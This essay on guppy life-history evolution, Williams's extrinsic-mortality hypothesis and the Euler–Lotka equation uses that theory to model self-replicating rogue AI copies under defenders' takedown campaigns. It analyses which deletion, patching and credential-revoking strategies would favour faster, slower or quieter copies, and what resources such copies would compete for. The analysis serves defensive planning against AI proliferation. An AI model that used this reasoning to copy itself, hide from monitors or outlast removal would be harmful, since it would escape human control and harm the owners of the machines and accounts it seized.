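If the risk stayed constant, a female would live for about another four months on average above the falls and less than two months below them. A male would live for about another seven weeks above the falls and three below. In both sexes, the death rate was a little over twice as high below the falls.

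But the extra deaths were spread evenly across all sizes of guppy and did not fall mainly on adults. This upset Reznick at first, because the theory he was using predicts that life histories will not evolve if mortality rises equally at every age, and he had already watched the guppies' life histories evolve twice.

Reznick's team offered a defence in 1996. Guppies grow faster at high-predation sites, so they spend less time as juveniles. If a juvenile's death rate doubles but it matures in half the time, its chance of reaching adulthood stays the same. The team found that guppies at high- and low-predation sites had a similar chance of surviving to first reproduction, but adults at high-predation sites were much less likely to survive each month. In this sense the extra danger fell on adults, even though fish of every size faced it.

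The problem with this defence is that predators alone do not make a young guppy grow faster. The guppy also needs enough food. A later and longer mark-recapture study again found high mortality and fast growth together, and suggested that models with crowding might explain the guppies better. By 2016, when Sridhar interviewed him, Reznick had given up the original explanation. He said that differences in mortality between ages were the one part of the 1990 paper that had not held up.

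### Four streams watched from the start

The early introductions could not show what caused the change, partly because nobody checked the fish for the first four years, when the timing of the change might have revealed the cause. If lower mortality by itself favours a slower life, selection should begin as soon as the fish arrive in safer water and be strongest then. If the cause is something that builds up as the population grows, the fish should change only after a delay.

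To test this, Reznick and a larger team moved guppies from one high-predation site on the Guanapo river to four streams that had no guppies, two in 2008 and two in 2009. They marked every founder, caught and counted the fish every month, and took scales for DNA. At each census they had a better than 90 per cent chance of catching any marked fish still alive. Every year they also brought young fish back to the laboratory and measured when their grandsons matured.

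Mortality fell as intended. Over the first four years, 87 per cent of females and 74 per cent of males survived each month, a higher rate than at natural low-predation sites. But later maturity in males took three years to appear in the two streams stocked in 2008. It took two years in the two stocked in 2009, although the difference in size there was no longer statistically significant a year later.

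Reznick and colleagues conclude that the main cause was crowding, which reduced the food available to each fish, and that the lower death rate was a lesser cause. The second pair of streams provides supporting evidence, because it started with three to six times as many guppies per square metre, and both the population peak and the change in males came a year earlier there.

The team tested several other explanations for the delay. If it had been caused by the time needed for new mutations to arise, the four streams would probably not have changed at such similar times. If useful genes had been present but rare, inherited variation in male size should have grown as those genes spread, but in the one stream with a full family tree it stayed roughly level for three years. If selection had started out weak because the founders were so badly suited to their new home, the populations should have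 struggled. Instead, they grew at once, with the number of adults rising by about 6 per cent a month in three streams and nearly 25 per cent in the fourth.

These checks make a direct effect of mortality less likely as the main cause, though they do not rule it out. Yearly samples could have missed a small early change, and the best genetic evidence comes from a single stream.

*Density‐dependent dispersal and habitat use in size‐structured populations*, published in 2025, reports an experiment in the two streams stocked in 2009. It describes the transplanted populations there as stable in size, with males maturing at 57 to 59 days and females at 80 to 83. The male ages are close to the average for transplanted males in the Aripo, but no control group was raised alongside the fish, so these ages can't show whether the populations have continued to evolve.

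### The fast breeders also lived longer

Biologists could also use guppies to test Williams's prediction that animals in dangerous places should age faster. Guppies from places where predators were common seemed ideal candidates because they bred early and heavily, and few survived long in the wild.

For *The Evolution of Senescence and Post-Reproductive Lifespan in Guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, Reznick's group raised 240 females from the Oropuche and Yarra rivers, again using the grandchildren of wild fish. They used 30 pairs of sisters from each of four sites and gave one sister in each pair more food than the other. Each fish lived alone in a tank, safe from predators, until it died. The analysis covered the 226 fish that did not die by accident.

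| River and diet | Average lifespan in days, high predation | Average lifespan in days, low predation |
|---|---|---|
| Oropuche, more food | 1,007 | 746 |
| Oropuche, less food | 1,031 | 844 |
| Yarra, more food | 851 | 699 |
| Yarra, less food | 803 | 788 |

The high-predation fish lived longer in all four comparisons, though by only about two weeks in the last. They also started breeding earlier and stopped later, and their risk of ceasing to reproduce rose more slowly with age. The rate at which litters shrank in old age did not differ reliably between the two groups. Reznick told the journalist Susan Milius that "the classical theory is incomplete" when the study came out in 2004.

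One measure did fit the classical theory. A startled guppy escapes with a burst of speed, which the researchers filmed at about 12 months of age and again at about 26 months. Young high-predation fish accelerated faster than young low-predation fish. Both groups slowed with age, but the high-predation fish slowed more, and by the second test there was no clear difference between the groups. The muscles and nerves of the high-predation fish seem to have aged faster, even though these fish lived longer.

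These guppies reproduced sooner and more often, yet lived longer when protected, so the traits of a "fast" life do not always occur together. A rogue AI lineage might also evolve faster copying without becoming more fragile, so defenders could not assume that a fast-copying variant would die out on its own.

The result has several possible explanations. One is that a guppy's litters get larger as it grows, so an older female has more to gain from staying alive. Crowding may also be involved. Another is that predators catch slow fish more easily. Predation would then favour guppies that stay fast during their best breeding years, which could slow ageing early in life and speed it up later. Young guppies from high-predation populations escaped quickly, which fits this idea.

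If that is right, guppies can evade some of the danger, and comparing streams doesn't isolate the effect of extrinsic mortality. The same fish may have evolved early breeding and fast escape for different reasons.

### Does adding danger speed life up?

Endler's and Reznick's transplants all moved guppies from dangerous sites to safer ones, whereas takedowns would increase the danger to AI copies. *Sex‐specific genetic differences in endurance swimming of Trinidadian guppies* reports that biologists have tried moving low-predation guppies to high-predation sites, but the introductions never succeed. The transplant results may therefore not hold in reverse, because a population that meets a sudden increase in danger may disappear before it can adapt.

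Discover's *Rapid Evolution Changes Species in Real Time* reports that Reznick also released cichlids at sites where guppies had lived without them, and that the guppies there evolved to mature earlier. This is the closest guppy counterpart to a new takedown campaign, and it suggests that age at maturity can evolve in either direction. But besides raising the guppies' risk of death, the cichlids would have reduced their numbers, leaving more food for the survivors.

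The guppy experiments show that a change of predators can produce inherited changes in the pace of life, and that in males this can happen within about seven generations. None of the experiments changed the death rate alone, so they do not establish that it was the cause. Testing that would require removing guppies at random, regardless of size or speed, while keeping the survivors' crowding and food supply the same.

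## Why does removing copies at random not favour faster copying?

If defenders deleted rogue copies at random, so that every copy ran the same risk whatever its age or copying speed, fast copiers would gain no extra advantage as long as the population was growing freely. Random removal lowers every lineage's growth rate by the same amount, so the differences between those rates don't change.

### A constant death rate drops out of the equation

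The Euler–Lotka equation fixes any lineage's growth rate r from its survival l(x) and its copying rate m(x):

1 = ∫ e^(−rx) l(x) m(x) dx.

Defenders now start removing copies at a constant rate μ, at every age. A copy's chance of escaping them until age x is e^(−μx), so its overall chance of reaching that age falls from l(x) to e^(−μx) l(x). Nothing else changes. If r′ is the lineage's new growth rate, then

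1 = ∫ e^(−r′x) e^(−μx) l(x) m(x) dx = ∫ e^(−(r′ + μ)x) l(x) m(x) dx.

This is the first equation with r′ + μ in place of r. Only one number solves it, because the integral shrinks steadily as that number rises. So r′ + μ = r, and the new growth rate, r′, is r − μ.

The proof does not depend on the shape of l(x) or m(x), so a lineage that copies itself within the hour and one that waits a month both lose exactly μ from their growth rates.

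The removal rate doesn't even have to stay the same over time. A random sweep that deletes nine copies in ten cuts every lineage to a tenth of its size, on average, and leaves the ratio between lineages as it was. (A lineage of three copies could still lose all three through bad luck.)

Moorad, Promislow and Silvertown (2019), in *Evolutionary ecology of senescence and a reassessment of Williams' 'extrinsic mortality' hypothesis*, extend the result from the timing of reproduction to every trait. Selection on a trait depends on how the trait varies with l(x) m(x) e^(−rx), summed over all ages. The extra deaths multiply l(x) by e^(−μx) and the growth discount, e^(−rx), by e^(μx), so the product stays the same. Random takedowns would therefore not favour hiding either, since a well-hidden copy would be as likely to be removed as any other.

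### A fast lineage and a slow one

In an invented example, copies in a fast lineage need one day to set up and then each make 0.5 copies a day. Copies in a slow lineage need five days, perhaps because they first secure their access to the machine, and then each make 1.5 a day. Takedowns are the only cause of death, and both lineages have plenty of machines to spread to.

For a lineage that makes B copies a day after a set-up time of a days, the Euler–Lotka equation reduces to

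B e^(−(r + μ)a) = r + μ.

The solution is r = 0.352 − μ for the fast lineage and r = 0.313 − μ for the slow one. The fast lineage's growth rate is higher by just under 0.04 a day at any removal rate μ, so the ratio of fast copies to slow ones doubles about every 18 days.

If fast and slow copiers each start with 100 copies, with their mix of ages already settled, 30 days without takedowns would produce about 3.8 million fast copies and 1.2 million slow ones. With takedowns at a rate of 0.3 per day, there would be about 470 and 150. Takedowns would make both populations more than 99.9% smaller, but fast copies would outnumber slow ones by about 3.2 to 1 in both cases.

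At removal rates between 0.313 and 0.352 per day, the slow lineage shrinks while the fast one still grows. The fast lineage is displacing the slow one at exactly the same pace as before the campaign began, but someone watching a real campaign might see the slow copies dwindle and wrongly conclude that takedowns had given fast copying an advantage. If the slow lineage had started with the higher growth rate, the same campaign could have left only slow copies.

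### Where the intuition goes wrong

Random removal seems to favour fast copying if one follows a single copy, because a slow copy must last five days before it can reproduce and a fast copy only one. When the removal rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3 per day, the share of slow copies that last long enough to reproduce falls from 61 to 22 per cent, while the share of fast copies that do so falls only from 90 to 74 per cent.

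This leaves out the discount on later copies in a growing population. Takedowns slow that growth and so shrink the discount. The table shows both effects for a copy made five days from now, in a population growing at the fast lineage's rate.

| Removal rate per day | Chance that the parent lasts five days | Worth of a copy made in five days, relative to one made now | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
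| 0 | 100% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 61% | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 22% | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 14% | 1.27 | 0.17 |

The last figure for worth is above 1 because the population is then shrinking.

de Vries and colleagues explain the cancellation with imaginary bats and mice. Both animals have five young each time they breed, but bats survive each year with a probability of 60 per cent and mice with a probability of 20 per cent. Each species has a type that breeds once and then dies, and a sturdier type that can breed twice. The second chance to breed raises a bat's lifetime number of young by 60 per cent, from 3 to 4.8, and a mouse's by only 20 per cent, from 1 to 1.2. (These totals allow for the risk of dying before breeding.) Bats therefore seem to have much more to gain from a sturdy body.

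But the bat population also grows three times as fast as the mouse population. Bats multiply by 3.51 a year, so a bat founds a family 3.51 times as large as that of a sibling born a year later. For mice the factor is only 1.17. When de Vries and colleagues compare growth rates, the second breeding attempt raises the rate by 17 per cent in both species.

Many biologists find this result hard to accept. In *Live fast and die young (maybe)*, Nettle (2022) recalls editing a paper that proved it and thinking that the equations must need rewriting. Nettle argues that "our intuitions don't do population thinking", meaning that people work out what would be best for one individual and forget that everyone else's prospects have changed too.

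The intuition is right for an individual whose own danger rises while the population's growth rate stays the same. Suppose a quarter of servers belong to hosts that never delete copies, the other hosts delete them at 0.4 per day, and each new copy lands on a server at random. Suppose too that a copy can tell which kind of server it is on and choose between the fast and slow schedules above. The whole lineage then grows at about 0.2 per day, wherever any one copy is. On a dangerous server, the fast schedule contributes nearly four times as much to that growth as the slow one, while on a safe server the slow schedule contributes about a third more than the fast one.

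An agent that copied itself sooner because it noticed a threat nearby could therefore be choosing well, even with no shortage of machines. Copying sooner would bring no extra advantage if the threat were the same everywhere.

Removing copies at random also leaves the mix of ages unchanged. Medawar's old test tubes were rare because most tubes broke before they grew old. In a freely growing population, old copies are rare even if none ever die, because most copies were made recently. The average running copy in the fast lineage is about 2.8 days old, whether defenders remove no copies or remove them at 0.3 per day. Investigators who knew only the ages of the running copies therefore could not work out the removal rate.

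### The dispute over Williams's hypothesis

Williams predicted in 1957 that higher adult death rates would lead to faster ageing, but offered no mathematical model. In 1966, W. D. Hamilton worked out mathematically how strongly selection acts on survival at a given age. According to *George C. Williams’ problematic model of selection and senescence* (Silvertown, Moorad and Promislow, 2020), the strength of selection depends on the share of newborns whose parents survived to that age. Williams had looked instead at the share of individuals who survive to it.

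The two measures can give very different answers. In the invented fast lineage, parents over five days old make about a quarter of all new copies, whatever the removal rate. A fault that crashed every fast copy at five days old would reduce the lineage's growth rate by about 0.11 per day, even at a removal rate of 0.3, when only 22 per cent of copies live that long. On Williams's reasoning, the fault should matter much less when so few copies reach that age.

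According to Moorad and colleagues, Hamilton did not point out the conflict with Williams, but later writers did. De Vries and colleagues list papers from as early as 1970 that argue against an effect of age-independent mortality, and Peter Abrams gave a fuller account in 1993. Day and Abrams (2020) summarise his findings in *Density Dependence, Senescence, and Williams’ Hypothesis*. In a freely growing population, extra deaths spread evenly over all ages don't change selection on ageing. If crowding keeps the population at a steady size and affects every age equally, Williams is right when crowding reduces births and wrong when it reduces survival. Other kinds of crowding can have more complicated effects.

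Hal Caswell argued more broadly in 2007 that, even in a crowded population, extra deaths don't affect the pattern of selection if neither they nor the crowding depend on age. Dańko and colleagues reply that this holds only where crowding acts uniformly on survival. Day and Abrams trace the disagreement to Caswell's definition of age-independent crowding. It included only crowding that reduced every entry in the table of births and survival by the same proportion, which has the same effect as reducing survival alone. It excluded crowding that cut births equally at all ages, although most people would call that age-independent too.

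Jack da Silva defended Williams in 2018 by arguing that no population can grow forever, so its long-run growth rate must average about zero. At zero growth, late offspring count as much as early ones. Day and Abrams reject this argument, even though they defend Williams in some cases. Something has to stop the growth, by preventing births or killing individuals, and da Silva's calculation set growth to zero without including whatever stopped it. Nettle compares this to imagining that you can blow air into a balloon without making it bigger.

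In 2019, Moorad and colleagues wrote that formal theory shows that Williams's prediction is wrong. They argued that extra mortality could alter selection only if it affected some ages more than others. Day and Abrams counted at least ten places in the paper where Moorad and colleagues called the hypothesis wrong, flawed or mistaken, and replied with a counterexample.

Their imaginary animal breeds at most twice, having one offspring in the first season and nine in the second. It can put more of its resources into surviving to the first season or into surviving from the first to the second. Its chance of reaching the first season is x, its chance of then surviving to the second is 1 − x, and an outside hazard reduces both by the same proportion. A high x means fast ageing, because survival is good early in life and poor later.

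With free growth, the best value of x is 0.6 whether the hazard kills 10 or 20 per cent of animals each year. It stays at 0.6 if crowding reduces survival. If crowding instead reduces births equally at both ages, doubling the hazard raises the best value from about 0.562 to 0.569. More danger then favours faster ageing, as Williams predicted, even though the hazard and the crowding affect both ages equally. The counterexample therefore works, although the shift is small.

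Silvertown and colleagues, who also wrote the 2019 paper, accepted the calculation ("This is correct, too") but not the way Day and Abrams described it. Day and Abrams use "extrinsic mortality" to mean the direct effect of a hazard, while Silvertown and colleagues count the total effect, including what happens once the population thins out. If extra deaths ease crowding and the survivors have more young, Silvertown and colleagues treat the added births as a second change that helps explain why selection shifts. They would rather biologists stopped testing Williams's hypothesis and worked from Hamilton's equations.

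De Vries and colleagues imagine an experiment in which a researcher kills a share of the animals in a population, and the survivors live longer because they have more room. The total death rate ends up where it started, and ageing does not evolve. One biologist might conclude that extrinsic mortality has no effect on ageing, and another that the experiment failed because it never raised the total death rate. De Vries and colleagues think both views have merit.

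For takedowns, the direct meaning is more useful because defenders choose how many copies to delete but not how the remaining copies respond to the extra room. They need to know what follows from the deletions, including any easing of competition for machines, and the outcome is the same whether or not that competition is called a separate cause.

André and Rousset (2020), in *Does extrinsic mortality accelerate the pace of life?*, use a deliberately simple model to reach much the same position. They agree that the usual intuition is wrong, but argue that a recent criticism confused the reason and so obscured earlier, sounder criticisms. On their account, extrinsic mortality can change the pace of life by affecting competition in a crowded population, not by leaving individuals little time to reproduce. The effect would therefore be limited to lineages that have begun to run short of some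 resource, rather than extending to every hunted lineage.

None of these writers disputes the result for free growth. They disagree about crowded populations, the meaning of "extrinsic" and how much credit Williams deserves. *The pace and shape of ant ageing*, a 2025 review, also treats crowding as essential to any prediction about the effect of age-independent mortality.

### Why the pattern still appears in nature

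Species that face more danger do tend to mature earlier and have larger litters. Nettle accepts this pattern and objects only to the claim that evolutionary theory predicts it without further assumptions. The pattern could come from crowding, or from dangers that affect some ages more than others.

Some of the evidence on ageing may also be misleading. Moorad and colleagues point out that many studies treat a short lifespan as a sign of fast ageing. But a higher death rate shortens lives by itself. If all deaths are random and a census counts survivors once a day, the average lifespan at a death rate of μ per day is 1/(1 − e^(−μ)) days. That is about 10.5 days when μ is 0.1 and 3.9 days when μ is 0.3, although neither population ages.

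We could easily make the same mistake with software. If copies lasted ten days before a crackdown and four days after it, they would seem to have shifted to a faster life, but they might be identical to the old ones and just get deleted sooner. Only their set-up times and copying rates would show whether their pace had changed.

### What the proof takes for granted

The cancellation depends on three assumptions, and real takedowns would probably break all of them.

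One assumption is that the risk of takedown is the same at every age. A copy that is still moving a large model onto a new server may be easier to notice than one that has finished. Defenders might instead find mainly old copies, which have had more time to leave traces. Either way, takedowns would reduce survival more at some ages than at others, and a single μ could not describe them.

The proof also assumes no crowding, so each deletion removes a copy without helping the others. Once suitable machines run short, a deletion may free a place for another copy. Growth then falls by less than the extra deaths, and the two effects need not cancel. In the invented example, the fast lineage's lead is guaranteed only while both lineages have room to spread.

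Finally, the proof assumes that copies cannot evade removal. If defenders find noisy copies more often than quiet ones, removal slows a noisy lineage's growth more, so a noisy lineage that was growing faster can fall behind a quiet one.

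## When does crowding make removal favour a faster life?

No lineage can grow forever. Without takedowns, the fast lineage in the invented example would go from one copy to a million in about 40 days and to a billion in about 60. Well before then it would probably run short of machines, money or something else it needs.

A population of copies can stop growing because its members make fewer new copies, because more of them die, or both. Each deletion from a crowded population gives the survivors some relief, which Dańko and colleagues call compensation. Removal can favour a faster life if this relief lets the survivors make more copies, but it may make no difference if they live longer instead.

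### When crowding cuts copying

Suppose that copies try machines at random and find more and more of them occupied. Crowding then reduces every lineage's copying rate by the same proportion, and growth stops when the average copy makes exactly one other before defenders remove it. In a population of steady size, a late copy is worth as much as an early one, so the lineage with the higher lifetime output wins. For a lineage that makes B copies a day after a set-up time of a days, lifetime output without crowding is

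R0 = B e^(−μa) / μ,

where μ is the removal rate. Crowding multiplies both lineages' output by the same factor, so it does not affect which is higher.

As before, fast copies need one day to set up and then make 0.5 copies a day, while slow copies need five days and then make 1.5. The last column assumes that copying falls in proportion to the share of machines already occupied.

| Removal rate per day | R0, fast | R0, slow | Winner | Machines occupied in the end |
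|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 9.1 | Slow | 89% |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | Slow | 64% |
| 0.275 | 1.38 | 1.38 | Neither | 28% |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 1.12 | Fast | 19% |

At a removal rate of 0.1, the slow lineage wins even if the fast one fills the machines first. Once the machines are full, each fast copy only replaces itself, while a slow copy makes about two others in its lifetime. At a rate of 0.3, a slow copy among fast ones makes only about 0.9 others, so the slow lineage shrinks, but slowly, taking about two months to halve.

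The intuition about short lives is correct here. In a population of steady size, late copies count as much as early ones, so there is no discount on late copies for heavier removal to shrink.

In this example, removal favours speed only in a narrow range, from 0.275 per day to 0.352 per day, at which even the fast lineage dies out. Defenders would give fast copies the advantage only once they were removing copies at more than three-quarters of the rate needed to eliminate them all. Other numbers would give a wider or narrower range.

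The result is the same if crowding kills new copies instead of preventing them, as long as every new copy has the same chance of failing. De Vries and colleagues model a version of this with territorial animals, whose young can settle only where an adult has died. A new copy that needs an empty machine is in much the same position. But if crowding adds a daily risk throughout set-up, slow copies face it for five days and fast ones for one, so the fast lineage wins at every removal rate.

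### When crowding harms every copy alike

Suppose instead that crowding raises every copy's death rate by the same amount. The fast lineage stops growing when its total death rate reaches 0.352 per day. Crowding accounts for 0.252 of that if defenders remove copies at 0.1 per day, and 0.052 if they remove them at 0.3. The total is the same in both cases, so the slow lineage shrinks by just under 0.04 per day in each. The fast lineage wins whatever the removal rate, so removal gives it no extra advantage.

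This kind of crowding can act in bursts. In one of de Vries and colleagues' simulations, a population grows freely until it passes a limit, and then 90 per cent of animals of every age die. Extra random deaths still don't affect which type wins. Defenders would create this kind of crowding if they ignored a lineage until it became large, then removed most of its copies at random.

Crowding could also slow down everything a copy does, for example if many copies shared one processor. If set-up and copying slow down in the same proportion, removal again doesn't change which lineage wins. Halving both speeds has the same effect on lifetime output as doubling the removal rate. The fast lineage therefore keeps growing until the removal rate divided by the copies' relative speed reaches 0.352, whereas the slow lineage stops growing at 0.313. Heavier removal leaves fewer copies, each running faster,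 but the fast lineage still wins.

### More realistic lives

The copies in this example never age, and their only trade-off is between a short set-up and a high copying rate. De Vries and colleagues studied a different trade-off, between having many young and ageing slowly. They simulated a fast type that aged and a slow type that did not age but had fewer young, then calculated how many young the slow type needed to outcompete the fast type. If that number rises with extrinsic mortality, higher extrinsic mortality favours the fast type.

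They tried ten kinds of crowding, and the results depended on which animals crowding harmed:

- When crowding reduced births or kept the young from establishing themselves, extra mortality favoured the fast type.
- When crowding reduced survival equally at all ages, extra mortality had no effect.
- When crowding killed adults but spared the young, extra mortality favoured the slow type.

In the last result, more random deaths let the slow type benefit more from its sturdier body, even though they make old age rarer, because fewer animals then die from crowding. When random deaths are few, the population is crowded and crowding kills many of the older animals, so the slow type gains little from a body that does not wear out.

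Something similar happens in the invented example if crowding kills only copies more than five days old. The fast lineage still wins, but its lead narrows as removal increases. Once the fast lineage has stopped growing, a slow copy makes on average about 0.41 new copies at a removal rate of 0.3, and 0.72 at 0.35.

Dańko and colleagues used a model in which animals divide their energy between growth, repair and reproduction, and can evolve to mature earlier or later. Higher extrinsic mortality led to earlier maturity, a smaller adult size and less repair when crowding reduced fertility, but had no effect on these traits when crowding reduced survival equally at all ages.

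When crowding reduced the energy available to every animal, higher mortality led to less repair but later maturity. The survivors had more food, so growing for longer let them produce more young later, despite the greater risk of dying before breeding. The copies in the invented example gain nothing from extra growth, which may be why slowing them all down gives a different result. A real copy might benefit from growth, for instance by using spare processor time to take over a better machine before making copies. Heavier removal could then favour a longer set-up.

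In a later paper, Dańko and colleagues describe a continuum between crowding that kills only the young, where the strategy with the highest R0 wins, and crowding that affects all ages equally, where the strategy with the highest r wins. Real crowding will often fall in between, where neither measure is exactly right. The effect of extrinsic mortality weakens as crowding spreads to the adults.

This is more complicated than the once-popular division between "r-selected" species, which breed fast, and "K-selected" species, which live slowly in full habitats. That theory dominated life-history research in the 1970s but had fallen out of favour by the early 1980s, according to *r- and K-Selection Revisited* (Reznick, Bryant and Bashey, 2002). Dańko and colleagues blame part of its decline on a 1970 list of traits that paired full habitats with slow lives. But early reproduction can also evolve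 in a stable population if mortality is high and crowding reduces births or kills the young, so a rogue lineage that had filled every available machine would not necessarily slow down.

### What crowding does to guppies

Reznick's team concluded that crowding was the main reason guppies evolved slower lives in safer streams. Where predators are common, they thin the population and leave more food for each survivor.

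Reznick, Butler and Rodd (2001), in *Life-History Evolution in Guppies. VII*, compared pools with and without dangerous predators. Both held similar numbers of guppies per square metre, but the fish in high-predation pools were mostly small, and their total weight per volume of water was only about a quarter of that in the other pools.

| | High predation | Low predation |
|---|---|---|
| Dry weight of guppies (mg per cubic metre) | 126 | 530 |
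| Algal production (mg of carbon per square metre per day) | 352 | 152 |
| Young carried by females of equal size | 7.2 | 3.9 |

Young fish in high-predation pools also grew about 45 per cent faster over 12 days, though the difference was not statistically significant. The difference in food demand is smaller than the fourfold difference in weight, because small fish need more food per gram.

Because high-predation streams also tend to be less shaded, the comparison can't show how much of the extra food comes from thinning.

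Experiments can separate the two by changing the number of guppies in the same stream. Bassar, Lopez-Sepulcre and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental Evidence for Density-Dependent Regulation and Selection on Trinidadian Guppy Life Histories*, did this in natural low-predation pools. In these experiments and similar ones by the same group, the researchers roughly halved or doubled the usual density for 20 to 28 days. Populations grew faster after thinning and more slowly after crowding, mostly because the survival of juveniles and small adults changed. Bassar and colleagues also found that guppies from low-predation streams coped better with crowding than those from high-predation streams, as one would expect if crowding had shaped their evolution.

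A month is only a small part of a guppy's life, and a sudden doubling may not resemble natural crowding. Travis, Bassar and colleagues therefore spent 103 months following the four streams that Reznick's team had stocked in 2008 and 2009 (*Population Regulation and Density-Dependent Demography in the Trinidadian Guppy*, 2023). They measured how adult survival and the number of young fish joining the adult population changed with the total weight of guppies.

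In all four streams, fewer young fish per female reached adult size when guppies were more crowded. In one stream, each extra 0.1 grams of guppy per square metre was associated with about 0.07 fewer young reaching adult size per female per month. Crowding did not reduce adult survival, and in some streams adults survived slightly better at higher density. Travis and colleagues could not tell whether females were having fewer young or more of the young were dying, but theory predicts the same direction of evolution either way.

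Food appears to be the main limit. The researchers had thinned the trees over two of the streams to let in more light, and the guppy populations there became denser. In the sunnier of the two, the population was still growing slowly when the study ended. Reznick and colleagues had already found that as the guppies multiplied, juveniles grew more slowly in all four streams, and algae and invertebrates became scarcer than in guppy-free water upstream.

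Guppies therefore fit the case in which extra deaths favour a faster life. When predators kill some guppies, the survivors have more food. This mainly helps females reproduce and young fish survive, so it does not improve adult survival enough to offset the greater danger.

The results also weaken one explanation for the long lives of guppies from streams with many predators. Dańko and colleagues suggested that crowding might mainly kill older fish, and that if so, heavy predation could favour slower ageing. But in their model the effect on ageing was small and came with later maturity, whereas real guppies from these streams mature earlier. Travis and colleagues also did not find that crowding killed more adults, although they did not separate the oldest adults from the rest.

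### What would AI copies run short of?

No study has measured crowding in a population of rogue AI copies, so we can't assume the guppy results apply to them. Copies might run short of vulnerable machines, processor time, money or stolen credentials such as passwords and access keys. A takedown can either free these resources for other copies or put them out of reach.

| Resource | Takedown that frees it | Takedown that destroys it |
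|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable machines | Deleting the copy but leaving the security flaw | Patching the flaw |
| Processor time on a shared machine | Deleting one of the copies that use it | Disconnecting the machine |
| Money in a shared account | Deleting a copy that was spending it | Freezing the account |
| Stolen credentials | Deleting a copy but leaving the password or key valid | Cancelling the password or key |

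Competition for vulnerable machines is the closest match to the case in which crowding cuts copying. A copy that attacks machines at random will fail more often as other copies fill them, however long its own set-up takes. In the invented example, the fast lineage gains ground when more than about 72 per cent of the original machines are open (vulnerable and unoccupied), and the slow lineage gains ground when fewer are. The removal rate does not change this threshold, because random removal lowers both growth rates by the same amount. It affects which lineage gains ground only by changing how many machines are open.

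If defenders delete copies without fixing the flaw, each deletion leaves a machine open to another copy. Fast copies win at a removal rate of 0.3 per day because about 81 per cent of machines end up open, but slow copies win at 0.1 per day because only about 11 per cent do.

Patching removes the copy and closes the machine. If no new vulnerable machines appear, the number of open machines can only fall. The fast lineage gains ground at first, but if that number drops below the threshold, the slow lineage starts to catch up. Both eventually die out. Patching machines before any copy reaches them speeds this up.

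However, if new vulnerable machines arrive steadily and some copies survive, their numbers settle at the point where each copy only replaces itself. The strategy with the higher lifetime output then wins again, as it does when defenders leave the flaw in place. Patching would still leave far fewer copies running, but it would not by itself stop a high removal rate from favouring faster copying.

Processor time could work differently. If too many agents shared one GPU, as some did in Guan and colleagues' worm, they would all slow down. Deleting a few would speed up the rest, but wouldn't necessarily favour a shorter set-up. Disconnecting the GPU machine would slow agents down, because those using it would have to stop or crowd onto another one.

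When money is the limit, the effect of random deletions depends largely on what copies give up first. Suppose many copies pay for their servers and model calls from one account. If they stop launching new copies when funds run low, crowding cuts reproduction, and deletions can favour a faster pace of life. If they keep launching copies until the account is empty and servers of all ages shut down, crowding raises the death rate for all copies, and deletions may not change the pace at all. The instructions that copies inherit could therefore determine how the lineage responds to takedowns.

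A shared password or key creates crowding only if its use is capped, for example at a maximum number of requests per hour. Below that cap, an extra copy does not harm the others, and deleting it does not help them. Cancelling the key would be more like a sweep, since every copy that depended on it could stop at once.

Scarce targets alone do not make a population crowded. If suitable GPU servers are rare but copies occupy only a tiny share of them, deleting one copy barely improves the others' chances. A young lineage could spread slowly for lack of targets and still behave like a freely growing population. Even when a deletion frees a machine, other malware may take it over before another rogue copy finds it. Some populations grow only above a minimum size, so thinning them harms the survivors.

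Defenders could look for crowding by comparing surviving copies before and after a round of random deletions. If the survivors' attempts to copy themselves succeeded more often afterwards, the deletions had probably freed something they needed. If the success rate stayed the same but the survivors lasted longer, crowding had probably been killing them.

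## Does it matter at what stage copies are removed?

Extra deaths cancel out of the Euler–Lotka equation only if they raise the death rate equally at every age, and defenders probably don't search equally hard at every stage of an intrusion. An alarm may detect a copy while it is installing itself, an audit may find copies that have been running for several days, and a network monitor may detect only those that have started attacking other machines. Even when machines are plentiful, each kind of detection can change the balance between fast and slow copiers, and some favour fast copiers while others favour slow ones.

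### Deaths among the old and deaths among the young

Gadgil and Bossert worked out the basic theory in 1970. It concerns reproductive effort, the share of its resources that an organism puts into reproduction instead of growth or survival. In their 2002 review of r- and K-selection, Reznick and colleagues set out its predictions for a population that is growing freely:

- Extra deaths among older individuals favour earlier maturity and more effort at each age.
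- Extra deaths among younger individuals favour later maturity and less effort at each age.

Law (1979) developed a more general idea, that selection should shift resources towards the least vulnerable stages of life. If old animals are in danger, an animal gains little by saving resources for old age. If the young are in danger, each offspring is unlikely to survive, so a parent may do better to stay alive and breed again.

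Similar reasoning applies to ageing. Lenart, Psalmon and Towbin (2025), in *Timing of mortality during development alters the evolution of aging*, simulated populations of 10,000 individuals whose risk of death rose exponentially with age. They then cut that risk by 20 per cent from a chosen age onwards. Populations evolved to age faster than those without the cut if it began early in life, and more slowly if it began late. The effect usually reversed around the age of first reproduction.

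The discount on late offspring again explains the difference. Reducing deaths early in life lets more individuals live long enough to breed, which raises the population's potential growth rate and makes late offspring worth less. Reducing deaths late in life adds little to growth but gives individuals more time to benefit from ageing slowly.

### Culling the large and culling the small

In 2000, Stephen Stearns and colleagues tested how adult deaths affect the evolution of fruit flies by killing a much larger share of the adults in some populations than in others. As the theory predicts, flies in the populations with more deaths evolved to develop faster, lay more of their eggs early and die sooner even when nobody was killing them.

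Other researchers have compared culls of large or adult animals with culls of small or young ones. Renneville, Millot and colleagues (2020), in *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size*, review several of these experiments and add one of their own on medaka, a small fish.

| Animal | Duration | Result of removing the large or adult | Result of removing the small or young |
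|---|---|---|---|
| Water fleas | 150 days | Earlier maturity, slower growth while small | Later maturity, faster growth while small |
| Atlantic silversides | 5 generations | 2.5 g at 190 days | 4.5 g at 190 days |
| Soil mites | 70 weeks | Later maturity | Earlier maturity |
| Zebrafish | 5 generations | Maturity at a smaller size but the same age | Later maturity |
| Medaka | 6 generations | No change in size or maturity | Larger size, later maturity |

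The water fleas fit the theory best. Edley and Law (1988) culled six populations, leaving about 200 animals in each after every round. The survivors' descendants shifted their reproduction towards the sizes the researchers had not culled. Water fleas can reproduce by cloning themselves, so the change presumably came from some clones outreproducing others. Takedowns could select among lineages of exact copies in much the same way.

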